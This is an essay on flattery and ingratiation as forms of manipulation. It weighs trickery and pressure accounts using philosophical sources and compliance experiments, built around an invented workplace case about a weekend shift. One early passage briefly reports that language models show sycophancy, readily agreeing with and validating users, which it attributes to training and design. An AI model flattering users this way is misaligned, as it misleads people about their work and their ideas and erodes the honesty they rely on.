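# Flattery and Ingratiation as Manipulation: Trickery, Pressure and Sincere Praise

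## What are flattery and ingratiation, and why is it hard to say how they manipulate?

Flattery is praise offered to win someone's favour. It is a form of ingratiation, which means making oneself liked in order to gain some advantage. Most people would say that a successful flatterer has manipulated someone, but it is harder to say how. She may have tricked him into thinking too highly of himself, or she may only have put pressure on him by making it awkward to refuse her something. Philosophers have built accounts of manipulation around both trickery and pressure, but neither account fits flattery easily.

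### Flattery, compliments and servility

The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, describe an act of flattery as an explicit statement of someone's merits, typically an excessive one, meant to create a favourable attitude towards the speaker. Flattery can consist entirely of true statements, because praise can be excessive for the setting. In their example, a list of a scholar's degrees and awards suits the introduction to a public lecture but becomes flattery when someone recites it at a private dinner party. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point to another way of flattering without lying, in which the speaker says only accurate things but leaves out the faults, so that the praise as a whole is warmer than the speaker's real opinion.

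A compliment also states someone's merits, and it also pleases. The difference lies in the speaker's purpose, so the same sentence can be a compliment from one colleague and flattery from another. Writers disagree about which purposes count. For Wittig, in *Some Notes on Flattery*, the aim of pleasing the listener is enough, and a grandson who gushes over an unwearable hand-knitted sweater is flattering his grandmother. Eylon and Heyd would call that politeness or tact, unless the grandson is after something. Their narrower usage is the more helpful one for thinking about manipulation, because it ties flattery to an attempt to gain something from the person who hears it. (Psychologists call that person the target.)

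People who suspect flattery tend to ask "Do you really mean that?", but Wittig thinks they should ask "Why do you say that?", because truthful praise can still be calculated. A remark can be both sincere, in that the speaker believes it, and instrumental, in that the speaker offers it as a means to some further end.

Eylon and Heyd also compare flattery with bribery, since the flatterer and the briber each offer something pleasant in the hope of a return. But the flatterer has to hide the terms that a briber would state openly. Flattery is closer to tact in one respect, because both require sensitivity to another person's self-image. The flatterer, however, uses that sensitivity to further her own aims rather than to leave things unsaid and spare embarrassment, as a tactful person would.

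Servility is a standing disposition, whereas flattery is an act. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, traces one kind of servility to a failure to appreciate one's own equal basic rights, either because the servile person does not know of them or because he values them too little. Such a person might never pay anyone a compliment, and a flatterer may privately think himself superior to the person he flatters. In a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Eylon and Heyd quote, Aristotle sorted people who are too agreeable by their aims. He said the obsequious person has no end in view, while the flatterer wants his own advantage. Eylon and Heyd treat these as two poles of flattery. At the manipulative pole, the flatterer coolly seeks a particular benefit. At the obsequious pole, he wants attention and some appreciation from a superior, and he partly means what he says. They add that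 real flatterers move between the poles, and that even a cynical one becomes obsequious once flattery is a habit.

Writers disagree about who can flatter whom. Eylon and Heyd hold that people normally flatter their superiors, so a boss can compliment a subordinate but cannot ordinarily flatter one. Blank (2015), in *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, finds a counterexample in what the English essayist Mary Astell wrote in the 1690s about men flattering women. On Astell's analysis, a man's repeated praise teaches a woman which qualities to value in herself, and this puts him in the higher position whatever his social rank. Blank applies the same reasoning to teachers who praise their pupils by a standard that does not suit the pupils' talents. If Astell is right, a person can flatter an equal or an inferior as well as a superior, provided the flatterer has something to gain.

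### Jones's four tactics of ingratiation

Psychologists have mostly studied flattery as one part of ingratiation. The classic division of ingratiation into four tactics goes back to the social psychologist Edward Jones, whose book *Ingratiation* appeared in 1964. *Ingratiation as a political tactic*, an article on office politics, calls them other-enhancement, opinion conformity, rendering favours and self-presentation. EBSCO's summary of Jones's later work with Thane Pittman describes the same four more plainly. People who want others to like them give compliments, mention points of agreement, do favours, and describe themselves in attractive ways.

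Praise, the main subject here, differs from the other three because it can misinform the target and make him feel indebted to the speaker at the same time. A favour can make someone feel obliged, but it asserts nothing, so it cannot be false. Agreement does assert something, but usually about the topic of conversation. Praise is a kind of gift that also makes a claim about the target himself, a subject few people judge impartially.

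All four tactics are hard to identify from the outside because they are defined by their motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Roos Vonk counts any behaviour as ingratiation if it could make a person more likeable and the person does it for that reason. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper hopes to be liked and so get to borrow the friend's car afterwards. Without such a motive, it is simply helpfulness. Jones thought people typically want to be liked in order to get something else, such as a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. Vonk allows for other motives, such as smoothing a conversation or feeling better about oneself.

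The motive need not be conscious. Vonk writes that many people ingratiate themselves without noticing, and that the target often does not notice either. The ingratiator gets what he wants and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to look into it. A definition by motive therefore covers many people who would sincerely deny having the motive. It also fits poorly with the sycophancy of language models, their habit of agreeing with and validating users too readily, which Du and colleagues attribute to training and design rather than self-interest.

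### Manipulation, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which means giving someone good reasons to do something, and coercion, which means forcing them or making a threat so serious that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to resist it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, begins with Irving, who has tried reasoning with Tonya without success and is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to sulk. Charm, the first tactic on the list, is the nearest to flattery.

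Not everything in that middle ground is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression, even though clothes worn for one afternoon are poor evidence of what a person is usually like. Few people would call this manipulation. Some philosophers have tried to narrow the field by requiring that the influence be hidden from the target. This requirement fits subliminal advertising and the flatterer who conceals her motive, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because they are hard not to notice.

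On the trickery account, manipulation is similar to deception but broader. The manipulator puts the target into a faulty mental state. The plainest example is a false belief, but an emotion that does not fit the situation also counts, as does giving something too much or too little attention. Iago manipulates Othello this way by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

On the pressure account, the manipulator makes refusal worse for the target, by enough to influence him but too little to amount to coercion. A patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug may take it anyway because his doctor will be upset if he does not. Most philosophers who describe manipulation this way claim only that such pressure is one form of it.

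Flattery is a hard case because it can work by trickery or by pressure, and often seems to work by both at once. Suppose a man hears that he is the only person in the office with the judgement to handle a difficult client, and agrees to take the client on. He may have agreed because he now believes something false about his judgement. Or he may have believed none of it, and agreed because refusing someone so complimentary would have felt rude. His agreement is compatible with both explanations, and he may not know himself which is right.

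Each account is also hard to apply in detail. A trickery theorist has to say which mental state is faulty, and when the praise is true there is no obvious candidate. (Eylon and Heyd look for the fault in the target's belief about why the flatterer spoke.) A pressure theorist has to say what makes refusing harder. Irving clearly makes it harder when he tells Tonya that he will withdraw his friendship if she refuses. A flatterer makes no such threat. She offers something pleasant and then asks for something, and if refusing has become harder, it is because the target would feel a moment of embarrassment that nobody has mentioned.

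The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of charm illustrates the difficulty. It lists charm offensives with peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail as tactics that do not seem to involve trickery. The next paragraph, which opens the discussion of pressure, uses the other three as its model cases but leaves out charm. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but it makes sense, because a person who has come to like someone may simply want to please her, without being mistaken about the facts or afraid to say no.

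### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

Trying to settle such cases by asking whether the flatterer did anything bad conflates two questions that the encyclopedia entry separates. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. An answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and who also thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong, must conclude that nobody may ever influence anyone except by giving reasons, which few philosophers would accept.

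Defining manipulation as wrong would answer both questions at once, but most philosophers avoid doing so. Allen Wood argues that moral criticism should rest on objective facts about a situation, so a word like "manipulation" is more useful if it describes such facts and leaves the moral verdict open. Manipulation also looks justified in some cases. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is, hardly anyone would say that he acted wrongly on balance.

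The strength of the case against manipulation is still disputed. One view is that there is always some moral reason against it, which other considerations can outweigh. On this view, it would have been better for Irving to learn where the bomb was in some other way, if he could. Another view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that in some settings the presumption doesn't apply at all, as with a feint in sport. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, partly because so much of it eases ordinary social life.

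Whether flattery is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The two are easily confused because so much flattery seems trivial. Eylon and Heyd report that Thomas Aquinas usually counted it among the slight sins. A reader who feels that a bit of office flattery does no harm may conclude that it is not manipulation, but mild flattery could be manipulative and still perfectly excusable. It could also be objectionable for a reason unrelated to manipulation, such as dishonesty.

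### The shift example

We can vary one feature of flattery at a time by comparing four versions of a simple case. Dana is scheduled to work a weekend shift and wants her colleague Lee to take it. Before asking him, she tells him that the report he has just finished is excellent. Lee then agrees to take the shift.

Version A: The report is mediocre and Dana knows it. Lee believes her praise.

In Version B, the report is mediocre and Dana knows it. Lee can tell her praise is insincere, but he finds it awkward to refuse her after she has been so pleasant about his work.

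In Version C, the report is excellent and Dana thinks so, but she would not have said it if she had not wanted someone to take the shift.

In Version D, the report is excellent and Dana believes it is. She would have told Lee so whether or not she had a shift to give away.

In both A and B, the praise is false and Dana believes it is false. This sets aside a disagreement among trickery theorists, some of whom require that the target's mental state actually be faulty, while others require only that the influencer think it is. In A, Lee comes away with a false belief about his report, whereas in B he has no such belief and is moved instead by the awkwardness of saying no.

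C is a realistic case, since people do arrange to mean their flattery. Fradera (2016) describes research on directors of large American companies who each had an upcoming meeting with another director. Before meeting someone they hoped to win over, directors would think about that person in ways that made them like him more, which made their flattery more convincing. Such a director may well believe his compliment by the time he gives it, but he is still giving it to win the other person over.

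Lee could not see or hear any difference between C and D. Dana says the same words, and she believes them and the report deserves them just as much in both cases. If Lee asked whether she meant it, she could truthfully say yes in both. An honest Dana would have to give different answers only if he asked why she was telling him now.

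## Does flattery work by giving people false beliefs?

Eylon and Heyd think that it does. They write that flattery stands to compliments as lying stands to assertions. A liar needs her listener to take her words as a report of what she believes, and a flatterer needs hers to take her words as an honest compliment. If he realises that she is only after something, the attempt normally fails. (Eylon and Heyd allow that some targets see through flattery and enjoy it anyway, but they regard this as parasitic on the ordinary case.)

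### The counterfeit compliment

The comparison with lying draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argued that assertion is defined by the rule that you should assert only what you know. Listeners can learn from assertions because speakers are supposed to follow that rule. Eylon and Heyd think compliments are similar. When a capable colleague tells Lee that his report is excellent, he normally learns something about the report, because she would not have praised a bad one. A flatterer would have praised a bad one if that had served her purpose, so her praise cannot pass on knowledge even when it happens to be true. In that respect it is counterfeit, unlike a briber's gold coins, which keep their value whatever his reason for handing them over.

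The idea that flattery is a counterfeit comes from Plato's *Gorgias*, which pairs certain pleasing practices with the useful ones they imitate, such as pastry cooking with medicine and cosmetics with gymnastics. A person who receives an honest compliment gets pleasure and also learns how he is doing. Flattery gives him only the pleasure, and the two are hard for him to tell apart. Eylon and Heyd think sensible people can fall for flattery too. It is reasonable to care what competent people think of one's work, and someone who distrusted every compliment would be safe from flattery but lose much of what makes friendship worth having. They therefore call the target's weakness the vice of a virtue.

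The false belief can be very small. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius says he can win Caesar over by telling him that he hates flatterers. Caesar will agree that he does, and will be most flattered at that moment. His mistake is to think that flattery does not work on him. He need not also overestimate his victories or his wisdom.

### Merit, opinion and relationship

Someone who takes flattery for an honest compliment may form beliefs about his own merit, the speaker's opinion of him, and their relationship. In version A of the shift example, Dana is looking for someone to work on Saturday, so she praises a report of Lee's that she knows to be mediocre, and he believes her. Lee wrongly concludes that the report is excellent, that Dana thinks so too, and that the two of them are colleagues who read each other's work and say what they think of it.

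Suppose instead that the report in version A is excellent, but Dana wrongly thinks it mediocre and praises it in the same words as before. Lee is now right about his report but still wrong about what Dana thinks of it and why she came over to his desk. He would be just as wrong about both if she had never opened it. So a person can fall for flattery without overrating himself.

Mary Astell described the false belief about the speaker's opinion with some bitterness. In a passage that Blank quotes, she wrote that a man who flatters a woman really means "I have a very mean Opinion both of your Understanding and Vertue". He praises her because he thinks she is weak enough to be deceived. She believes he admires her when he in fact looks down on her, and her belief would be false even if she had every quality he mentioned.

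Eylon and Heyd point out that honest compliments usually belong to relationships in which people also criticise each other constructively, so a compliment suggests that such a relationship exists. Astell made criticism the test of this, writing that true friends go after a person's favourite fault, while the flatterer always soothes it. By that test, Lee would learn more about Dana from her comments on a report that had gone badly than from anything she says about this one.

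Some of these beliefs matter more than others to Lee's decision. The quality of his report is no reason to give up a weekend, and he could be very proud of it and still say no. But people do favours for colleagues who respect them, so the belief that Dana respects his work comes much closer to being a reason. If Lee found out before answering that the report was mediocre but that Dana honestly loved it, he would be disappointed in the report but might well take the shift anyway. He would probably feel used and keep his weekend if he instead found out that the report was excellent but Dana thought it poor. If these guesses about an invented man are right, a trickery account of this kind of flattery should rest mainly on what the target believes about the speaker.

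Other flattery does depend on the target's view of himself. In these cases, the flatterer praises the target for the quality her request requires. If she tells a man that only he has the judgement to handle a difficult client, she gives him a reason to take the client on, and it is a bad reason if his judgement is ordinary.

Some philosophers would treat the mistake about the speaker as the defining feature of manipulation in general. Radim Belohrad (2019), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. Nagging is a problem for this definition, as it is for others that require concealment, but the definition closely fits the flatterer in version A.

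### Inflated pride, misdirected attention and bad reasons

Trickery theories cover more than false beliefs. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers inside another person. The main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow the person's own view of what they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these ideals, or further away than they already are.

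The last qualification is useful for understanding flattery, because many targets already think well of themselves. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) observe in *Too Naïve to Lead* that flattery tends to agree with people's positive picture of themselves, which gives them little reason to examine the flatterer's motives. A conceited man may already believe everything a flatterer says about him. The flatterer can still make him more conceited, or get him to think about his talents when he should be thinking about her request.

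In Noggle's example of misdirected attention, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings up her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Everything he says about the job may be true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Flattery can misdirect attention in the same way, but with a more pleasant emotion. When Dana asks about the shift, Lee should be considering whether he has plans and whether he covered for her last time. If he is still thinking about his report, he may not consider either.

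On Noggle's view, this would be manipulation only if Dana meant to push the relevant considerations out of Lee's mind. Some flatterers presumably plan on this, for example when they make a request quickly while the target is still feeling pleased. Many others have no theory of how their praise will work and just expect people to be more obliging after hearing something nice. These flatterers may not intend any particular fault in the target.

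An emotion can also be out of proportion even when the beliefs behind it are true. A man who knows that he has written a good routine report may feel, after five minutes of admiration, as though he had written a masterpiece. Astell noticed a lasting form of this. She thought that women who overrated themselves in "smaller Matters", such as fashion and the power to attract men, could at the same time underrate their own moral worth. A woman whom men praise for her dress may indeed dress very well but give it too much importance, and correcting her beliefs about her clothes would not change that.

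Claudia Mills (1995) looks for the fault in the target's reasons. In her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The remark about the difficult client fits this definition exactly. The shift example fits less well, because Dana praises the report and asks Lee to take her shift without presenting the report's excellence as a reason to do so. Noggle objected to Mills more generally that some manipulators work on desires and emotions without trying to persuade anyone of anything, which he thought was part of what makes them so frustrating to deal with. Mills could reply that Dana does offer a disguised reason, namely that Lee should help her because she admires him. That reply would again place the fault in what Lee believes about Dana.

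Anne Barnhill (2014) adds a condition about the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing a person's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in the person's interest or are likely not to be in the present context. Suppose a manager tells a timid employee that he is the strongest candidate for a promotion. She believes this is false, but she wants him to apply and thinks he would be happy in the job. For Noggle this is manipulation, because she is trying to give him a belief she thinks is false. The case is less clear under Barnhill's definition, because the false belief may benefit this employee, although overestimating their chances typically harms people. The shift example is easier to classify, because Lee loses his weekend and may also stop improving a report that needed more work.

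### Whose standard makes a state faulty?

Philosophers disagree about whether the target's mental state must be faulty in the speaker's view or faulty in fact. Noggle and Mills both use the speaker's view. Noggle argues for this by analogy with lying, since whether someone is lying depends on whether she believes what she says, not on whether it is true. He adds that a rule against manipulation would be of little use if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it, and a speaker can always consult her own view of what is true and appropriate. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which the target's state must actually be faulty. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

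The two standards give different results when the speaker is a poor judge. Suppose Dana thinks everything Lee writes is brilliant. She sincerely tells him that his mediocre report is excellent, hoping he will be pleased enough to take her shift. By the objective standard, Lee ends up with a faulty belief about his report, but by the speaker's standard he does not, because Dana thinks she has told him the truth. Noggle accepts this kind of result even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear in others. He holds that this is not manipulation, because the racist thinks the fear is warranted, though it may be worse than manipulation.

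When Dana has misjudged a fine report, the results about the report's quality are reversed, because she is trying to give Lee a belief that she thinks is false but is true. Lee also believes that she admires the report, and this belief is false by either standard. People are often mistaken about the quality of a colleague's work, but much less often about their own opinion of it. So when flattery misleads the target about the speaker's opinion, the choice of standard rarely matters.

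The difficult case is a flatterer who misunderstands himself. Eylon and Heyd say that the obsequious flatterer, who craves a superior's attention and partly means his praise, does not fully see his own motives. His target may believe that the admiration is disinterested, and so may the flatterer. That belief is faulty by the objective standard but not by the flatterer's own. Noggle's argument that speakers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone looks weaker here, because such flatterers seem to be common and their ignorance is convenient to them.

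### Do targets judge a flatterer more kindly than observers do?

If flattery misleads its target about the speaker, bystanders should see the speaker differently, since the praise is not about them. Psychologists can test this with a design Vonk describes in *Ingratiation*, in which some participants deal with an ingratiating person while others watch the same behaviour directed at someone else. Vonk ran such experiments with college students and published them in 2002 as *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. Targets judged the flatterer more favourably than observers did. According to Rogers and colleagues' summary, observers were also more likely to attribute cynical motives to the flatterer.

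There are at least two ways to explain the difference. Targets may want to believe the praise because it makes them feel good about themselves, and so have little wish to question it. Or they may be too busy to question it, since they must think of a reply and look pleased, while an observer is free to wonder what the speaker is after. Vonk favours the first explanation. If Vonk is right, the target's mistake comes partly from what he wants to believe, and more time to think would not necessarily correct it.

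Other evidence on the difference between targets and observers is mixed. Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae* cites an experiment by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, published in 2000, in which people doubted a salesperson's sincerity more when they took the role of an observer than that of the customer. This agrees with Vonk. But without a group of observers who hear no compliment, a study of this kind can show only that flattery impresses targets more than observers, not whether it impresses observers at all.

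Cavazza and Guidetti did include such a comparison, in a political setting. They had 63 Italian university students read an excerpt of about 250 words from a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. In one condition, the candidate added that he had always valued the students of the reader's own department. In another, he said this to philosophy students, none of whom took part in the study, and in a third he paid no compliment. The students rated him highest when he praised their own department and lowest when he praised nobody. Ratings from the observers, who read him praising the philosophers, fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. The observers also did not find him more manipulative or hypocritical than the flattered students did.

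Because all the participants were students, the researchers worried that praise for philosophers might have felt partly like praise for the participants themselves. They recruited 175 students for a second experiment, in which an invented politician addressed either university students or farmers. They dropped 41 participants who could not remember which audience he had spoken to. Praise again improved opinions of the speaker, whether he praised students or farmers, and suspicion of his motives did not account for the effect.

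These results suggest that observers are not always suspicious, but they do not overturn Vonk's. A line of praise for a whole department is very different from a personal compliment, and a study with about twenty people in each condition could easily miss a moderate difference. The first experiment also found no sign that praise made people read less carefully. Students who read a flattering speech wrote down about as many thoughts as the others, about the same share of those thoughts were favourable, and they remembered the speech slightly better. However, someone reading alone has none of the distractions of a person being flattered face to face.

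Even a reliable difference between targets and observers would not show that the targets are the mistaken ones. Observers may be too cynical, and a target knows things that an observer doesn't, such as how hard he worked on the report and whether Dana has praised his work before when she wanted nothing.

Observers may be wrong when they conclude that flattery has fooled someone. In seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants altogether, Rogers and colleagues found that people who see a leader grant favours to a flatterer often conclude that the leader has naively fallen for it. These observers are in effect applying a trickery account, because they infer from the favour that the leader was fooled. Rogers and colleagues point out that observers may think this even if the leader recognised the flatterer's motive and granted the favour anyway.

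### Praise that the target discounts

People do not believe everything pleasant they hear about themselves. *Sincere praise and flattery* reports an experiment in which faces on a screen praised participants, who rated flattery as less reliable than sincere praise. Flattery still made them happier than the control condition did, and they liked the flattering face more than the control face. The more participants tended to seek praise, the less they differed in how much they liked the sincere face and the flattering one (a correlation of −0.42).

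Vonk's students also generally liked their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, ISHN's short report of the 2002 experiments for safety managers. This seems to count against the view that flattery works through false beliefs. If liking does not depend on believing the compliment, a false belief seems to play no part in producing it.

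But Eylon and Heyd require only that the target take the compliment to be honest, and an honest compliment can be mistaken. A student who thinks "she overrates me" has rejected the flatterer's description of him and accepted that she holds a high opinion of him. If she does not, he has been deceived about the thing that probably matters more to him. The finding counts against a theory on which flattery must inflate the target's view of himself. It would count against Eylon and Heyd only if the students had also thought that their admirers did not mean what they said. (Work by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, which the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises, suggests that flattery can have some effect even on people who have consciously corrected for it.)

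The same distinction applies when a target complies without changing his self-assessment. Lee might think his report is mediocre both before and after Dana praises it. He might also think she was generous to see something in it, and take the shift to keep the good opinion of such a generous colleague. A researcher who measured only his rating of the report would find no change and might conclude that he had not been tricked. To test the trickery account properly, the researcher would also have to ask what Lee thought Dana's opinion was and why he thought she had mentioned it. The researcher would then have to correct those beliefs for some targets before the request and see whether fewer of them agreed.

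Eylon and Heyd observe that a person who discovers he has been deceived or defrauded feels stupid or angry, while a person who realises that flattery has impressed him feels embarrassed and ashamed. This fits awkwardly with their own comparison of flattery to lying. If the flatterer had simply given an unsuspecting target a false belief, anger would be the natural response. Shame makes more sense if the target half knew, and let himself be persuaded because he enjoyed it. Eylon and Heyd accept this, saying that flattery takes two and that people tend to suppress evidence against the sincerity of their admirers. Their view is close to Vonk's explanation by self-regard. The target often does part of the deceiving himself, but he still ends up with a false belief, and the flatterer still counts on his having it.

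In Version B, Lee sees through the praise and agrees because refusing would be awkward. This case is harder for the trickery theorist to explain. Lee has no new pride in his report, he knows what Dana thinks of it, and he can guess why she brought it up. Noggle might say that Lee gives the awkwardness too much weight. He says something similar about a man who sulks to get his choice of restaurant when it is his friend's turn to choose, hoping that her sympathy will make his preference count for more than it should. But Lee may simply dislike an awkward moment with Dana more than he dislikes working on a Saturday. If so, he has weighed the two correctly, and it is hard to find a faulty mental state that Dana has caused.

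## Does flattery work by making people feel warm or obliged?

Perhaps Lee has made no mistake in Version B, and Dana has changed his situation. An hour earlier he could easily have turned her down, but now he would be turning down someone who has just complimented his report. Philosophers who treat some manipulation as pressure have cases like this in mind, and psychologists have studied what the pressure consists of and whether flattery exerts it.

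### Between persuasion and coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest pressure accounts in their 1986 book on informed consent. Their example is a patient who takes a drug because his doctor would otherwise be upset. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the doctor has made his feelings clear, and the patient is intimidated but also hopes that agreeing will improve their relationship. He could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but it would be awkward, and the doctor's authority makes it more so.

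The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg ranked ways of influencing someone by how much force they involve, from compulsion through coercion, milder coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He drew the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting him to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) focused more on what the influencer is trying to do. On their account, a manipulator has given up trying to convince the other person in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on whatever features of his motivation she thinks she can manipulate.

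Flattery is not very similar to the doctor's case, because the doctor has authority over the patient and announces his displeasure in advance, whereas a flatterer often has less power than her target and gives no such warning. On Feinberg's spectrum, flattery might count as enticement, which he places closer to simple requests than persuasion is. Flattery easily meets Kligman and Culver's definition, because vanity is as manipulable as any other part of a person's motivation. But if working on someone's vanity is enough to count as pressure, calling flattery pressure explains little about how it works.

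It is more useful to define pressure strictly, as conduct that makes refusing worse for the target than it would otherwise have been. The patient is under pressure because refusing means facing an upset doctor, which he would have avoided if the doctor had kept his feelings to himself. If Dana's praise makes Lee more eager to agree but makes refusing no worse for him, she has influenced him without pressuring him.

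Joseph Raz would deny that pressure in the strict sense is manipulation. In his view, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and perverts how the person chooses among them. A doctor who makes refusal unpleasant changes one of the patient's options, which would be closer to mild coercion. But Raz's distinction would also exclude nagging and emotional blackmail, which most people would readily call manipulative.

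### Liking, reciprocity and esteem

Dana's praise might make Lee like her, make him feel that he owes her something, or make him want to keep her good opinion. Any of these could lead him to take the shift, but not all of them would leave him worse off if he refused.

If Lee likes Dana more, he may simply want to please her. That makes taking the shift more attractive, and if he refuses, he is no worse off than he was that morning. He does miss the pleasure of pleasing her, but if that counted as pressure, an employer would be pressuring every applicant to whom she offered a good job. Warmth is therefore not pressure in itself, though it can become pressure if Lee comes to like Dana so much that he can't bear to disappoint her.

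A feeling of debt, by contrast, is a case of pressure because it is uncomfortable. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that people nearly everywhere accept a norm of reciprocity, that they should help those who have helped them. Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, describes obligation as a motive that comes from an uncomfortable feeling of indebtedness. Lee can get rid of the feeling by taking the shift, but if he refuses, he is left with a discomfort he did not have before Dana praised him. He also had little chance to avoid it, because he could not hand back a compliment as he could an expensive present.

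Gratitude can also lead people to repay a favour, but without the discomfort of obligation, since a grateful person is usually glad to do something in return. Shaw cites later experiments in which people who had received a favour felt more grateful but no more obliged, and in which gratitude, unlike obligation, made them more likely to comply. If praise works through gratitude, it works by making people feel warm, even though an observer would see repayment in both cases.

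The wish to keep someone's good opinion is harder to classify. Suppose that if Lee refused, Dana would go back to thinking of him as she did last week. He would lose something her praise had given him, but he would end up where he started. If she would instead think him selfish or ungrateful, refusing would leave him worse off than if she had never come over, and that is pressure. The doctor's patient seems to have both kinds of motive, because he wants to avoid annoying the doctor by refusing and hopes that agreeing will improve their relationship.

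It also matters what the flatterer praises. Refusing to work on Saturday would not change the quality of Lee's report, so it could not prove Dana wrong about it. If she had told him that he was the most helpful person in the office, refusing would be evidence against the compliment. Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance* summarises an experiment published in 2003 by Burger and Caldwell, in which people who were told that they were thoughtful and caring were more likely to agree to a larger request for their time. The textbook explains the result by how the participants saw themselves. They may have cared more about continuing to see themselves as caring than about the speaker's opinion, but in either case they had something to lose by refusing.

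### Experiments with favours

One way to separate these motives is to ask what Lee would do if Dana could never find out. He would then have no reason to fear losing her good opinion, but he might still help because he liked her or felt indebted to her. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, tested this with favours instead of praise. They did a small favour for some of their 166 undergraduates and then made a request of all of them. Some students expected the person who had done the favour to learn whether they complied, and others did not. The favour increased compliance in both situations, but students complied more when they thought he would know. Concern for his opinion therefore seems to explain part of the compliance, but not all of it.

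Students who complied in private may have felt indebted to the person who asked, or they may just have liked him. The best-known attempt to separate the two explanations is Dennis Regan's 1971 experiment. Students first overheard an accomplice, posing as another participant, being either pleasant or rude on the telephone. He then brought some of them a soft drink, and later asked all of them to buy raffle tickets. Those given a drink bought roughly twice as many tickets as the others, while his telephone manner made only a small difference. Regan concluded that people return favours because they feel they should, rather than because they like the person who did the favour.

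In *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation* (2003), Goei, Lindsey and colleagues treated liking and obligation as separate routes from a favour to compliance, and tested both with 73 women students. According to Shaw, they found liking to be the stronger influence, the opposite of Regan's conclusion. Shaw objects that neither their experiment nor Regan's controlled liking and obligation independently of each other.

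Shaw tried to do this in three small experiments for a master's thesis. Students arrived at a fourth-floor library for a study. A helper shelving books told them the study had moved to the basement, walked them down, and asked on the way whether they would come back afterwards to help with the books. In the first experiment, the helper then bumped into someone. When she apologised kindly, 15 of 20 students came back to help her, compared with 8 of 20 when she said nothing. When she swore at the other person, 10 of 20 came back, possibly because some students found the insult funny.

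The second experiment varied obligation. The helper either complained that showing people the way had kept her from her work all day, or said that she was glad of the break. Fourteen of 20 students came back in each case, compared with 9 of 20 when she said neither. If students had helped because they felt indebted, those who had taken up her time should have helped more than those who had given her a break.

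The third experiment combined the two, with 11 students in each group. None came back for a helper who had been rude to a stranger and had complained about the trouble they were causing. Six came back when she had made the same complaint but had been considerate to the stranger. When she had said she was glad of the break, four came back in each case, whether she had been rude or considerate. Shaw concluded that creating an obligation doesn't help someone the target dislikes. That would explain why flatterers take care to be pleasant, but groups of 11 are too small to settle the matter. The thesis also reports that when the events came in a different order, 5 of 11 students helped the rude helper who had complained.

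The size of the request may explain some of the disagreement. In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction*, Baron (1971) used similarity and favourable ratings to lead some of 60 women to like another person. Liking increased compliance only when the request was fairly large. Perhaps people will do a small favour for almost anyone who asks. A weekend shift is a larger request, so on this evidence Lee's feelings about Dana could easily affect his answer.

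### Experiments with compliments

A compliment usually takes far less effort or money than a favour, so results about favours may not carry over to praise. Grant, Fabrigar and Lim tested compliments directly in 2010. Sarkar's *Why Do People Love Getting Compliments?* describes what appears to be their experiment. An actor posed as the psychology student running a survey, chatted with people while they filled it in, and complimented some of them. The actor then asked everyone to help hand out flyers for a university careers event. Of those who had been complimented, 79 percent agreed, compared with 46 percent of the others.

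In *I'll scratch your back if you give me a compliment*, Grant, Krieger and colleagues (2021) ran two further studies to find out why compliments increase compliance. They reminded some participants of the norm of reciprocity, then gave everyone either complimentary or neutral feedback from a stranger, who later made a request. Compliments increased compliance in both studies, but the researchers found no evidence that they did so by improving people's mood or making them like the stranger. The effect depended on whether people had been thinking about reciprocity, and Grant and colleagues concluded that compliments work at least partly by invoking that norm.

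This is the best evidence that flattery can work through reciprocity. It is weaker evidence that flattery works through pressure, because a person thinking about reciprocity could feel either uneasy about owing something or pleased to have a chance to do something nice in return. Liking may also have had an influence that wasn't detected.

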